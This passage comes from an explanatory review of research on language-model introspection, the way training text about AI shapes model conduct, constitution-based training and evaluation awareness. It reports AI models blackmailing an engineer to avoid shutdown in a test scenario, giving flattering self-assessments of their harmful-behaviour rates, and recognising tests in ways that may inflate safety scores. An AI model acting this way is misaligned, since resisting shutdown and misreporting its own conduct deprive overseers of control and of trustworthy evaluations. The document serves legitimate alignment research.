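These scores are for whichever layer worked best, and some of the questions have only two possible answers. A single steering vector did about as well as the adapter. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping them produced fitting answers only 10–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" rather than drawing on any general knowledge of themselves.

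An even simpler explanation for the first row is that the vector makes the model favour anything to do with risk. This would change both its choices and its answer to "risk or safety?" without the model using any fact about itself. A tester can check this by asking the model what a stranger prefers, because a model that answers "risk" for everyone is not describing itself.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes a later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices by weighing several attributes, with randomly generated weights. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its choices. A general liking for some word explains this result less well, because it would not produce the right numbers.

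### Is the answer about this model?

If models could report their own tendencies honestly, overseers could ask about situations that are too costly to test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such reports contain anything specific to the model that gives them. They measured 12 models from six companies on nine sets of behavioural tests, including how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked for predictions of these rates and compared them with predictions that did not depend on self-knowledge. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 useless:

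| Who answers, and about whom | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers predicted its behaviour no less accurately when the question was about AI agents in general instead of the model itself. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own description did, and the best predictor, at 0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models. Models differed a great deal from one another on some of the tests, so there were differences for self-descriptions to capture. Three recent large models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than the smaller ones. Asking a model about itself did consistently make the answer more flattering,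 with estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than when the same question was about AI agents in general.

This supports the critics who argue that a model describing itself is matching a persona, in this case a typical AI assistant. It doesn't refute Betley and colleagues, whose models had just been trained intensively on one unusual habit. But a habit like that is easier for a model to report than the tendencies an overseer usually wants to know about, which nobody put there on purpose.

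Training may help models report on themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and took this as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training improves predictions only narrowly. It also changes the behaviour, so the model partly describes how it behaved before the training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report habits they have learned, because reports without such training are unreliable, and leaves open whether this is introspection. For now, an overseer should always ask the model the same question about AI assistants in general and count only the difference between the two answers as self-knowledge.

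### When text about AI shapes conduct

A model can be poor at describing itself and still act on descriptions of AI. In an early demonstration, Marks and colleagues (2025) used documents to train a model to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training. One bias, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Later training included examples of only some of these biases, but the model began to act on others as well. The examples could teach the model to do what reward models score highly, and the documents described what else would score highly.

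Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether ordinary writing about AI has such effects. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. Two of the models read an extra 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved either badly or well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often it chose the bad one:

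| Text about AI in training | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the fairer test, because each scenario in the first column had, on average, more than 2,700 documents about similar situations. In the second column's scenarios, stories of good behaviour still had a large effect, but stories of bad behaviour had none. The effect of removing text is harder to interpret, because the filter took out over 9% of the pretraining data, including fiction about hostile non-human characters.

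All the models then received the same fine-tuning, which weakened the effects but did not remove them. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on text about good AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad AI throughout pretraining also did better than the ordinary one. Adding that text only near the end of pretraining, however, caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

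The models were small, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The prompt also told the model that it was an AI assistant, so the model didn't have to work out that text about AI applied to it. The experiment shows that a model plays "an AI" the way its training text portrays AI, which is again the persona explanation.

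Training text about users can also affect a model's behavior. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on articles that described the same uses of AI but gave users different motives. Copies that had read about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. They also shared less money with people in a trust game. When a partner had a record of cheating, they sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. Training on text about misaligned AI did not have the same effects. So statements about a model's situation can change its behavior without describing the model, and an overseer who searches training data only for descriptions of AI systems will miss them.

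### Teaching values by description

Anthropic uses these effects deliberately. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long account of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. According to the document, it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic adds in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses the text to write training data, including data that helps it learn what the constitution contains.

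*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how well this works. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. None of this material was written to resemble the tests. In a fictional scenario where a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than the same material rewritten as conversations. The researchers suspect that models learn facts about the world mainly from documents, and that a conversation in which an assistant states new facts may teach a model that assistants make things up.

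Their results also show that a developer can teach a model a great deal about a character without the model always connecting that character to itself or acting as that character. After this training, models answered "What do you think?" and "What does Claude think?" differently, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI it was playing had a name other than Claude.

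Unlike examples alone, descriptions can cover situations that nobody thought to demonstrate. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage is real but fragile. They trained models on documents about a charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments where the choice that followed the charter also made the most profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples instead favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

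Both versions of the model retained knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often when asked, so an overseer who only asked about values would have noticed no difference. The documents also had only a weak effect on compliance with rules that they contained but the fine-tuning examples did not, raising it from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The increases were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that developers at large companies may have better methods. Still, a description of a behavior in the training data is better evidence that a model is capable of it than that the model will do it.

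The objection about personas matters less when we want a model to behave well than when we want it to report its own faults. If a model avoids blackmail because it is playing a decent character, the engineer is just as safe, as long as the model stays in character. But if it reports its faults by describing a typical AI assistant, the report is almost no evidence about that model.

### Recognising a test

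Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier reading internal states separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 where 0.5 is chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the strongest models can classify transcripts as tests or real use well above chance when asked.

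When developers release a model, they now report on whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, a judge linked a concrete choice by the model to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card barely addresses how, or how much, this recognition changes behaviour.

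OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", where a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI later added a warning that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere, and that readers should also consider the findings on test recognition. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points to a security exercise with an illegitimate shortcut. Astra never tried to take the shortcut, but it reasoned about grading in about half of the runs. This weakens the good result, although a security puzzle is openly an exercise, and a model can think about its grade without suspecting that its honesty is being tested.

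It is unclear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that one group found that strengthening or weakening this recognition inside a model changed safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. Another group found that adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

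These figures don't show how models recognize a test. A model may notice clues in the prompt, such as an implausibly neat story, or it may have read about the test in training. More realistic prompts remove the clues, but to deal with published descriptions of a test, developers have to filter them out of the training data or write new tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 finding that what models learn about tests in training may make them behave more safely in those tests, even when they never mention being tested. If so, the test scores overstate how safe the models are.

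A controlled test can separate the two sources. Suppose that a tester fine-tunes two copies of a model on many paraphrased documents about an invented safety test. Copy A reads that its stories always take place at a lighthouse, and copy B reads that they take place at a vineyard. Neither sees an example. The tester then shows both copies the same 100 lighthouse stories and 100 vineyard stories and asks whether each is a test:

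| | Lighthouse stories called a test | Vineyard stories called a test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A, which read about lighthouses | 60 | 35 |
| Copy B, which read about vineyards | 40 | 55 |

Clues in the stories affect both copies alike. When a copy had not read about the setting, it called an average of 37.5% of the stories tests, and the stories themselves or a general habit of suspicion must explain those answers. The contribution of the documents is

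((60 − 35) + (55 − 40)) / 2 = 20 percentage points

The tester should also compare how the two copies behave in each setting without asking them anything, because the question itself suggests a test. If copy A is more careful at the lighthouse and copy B at the vineyard, the documents have changed their behavior. If they behave alike, the model can make the inference, but the tester has not shown that it acts on it.
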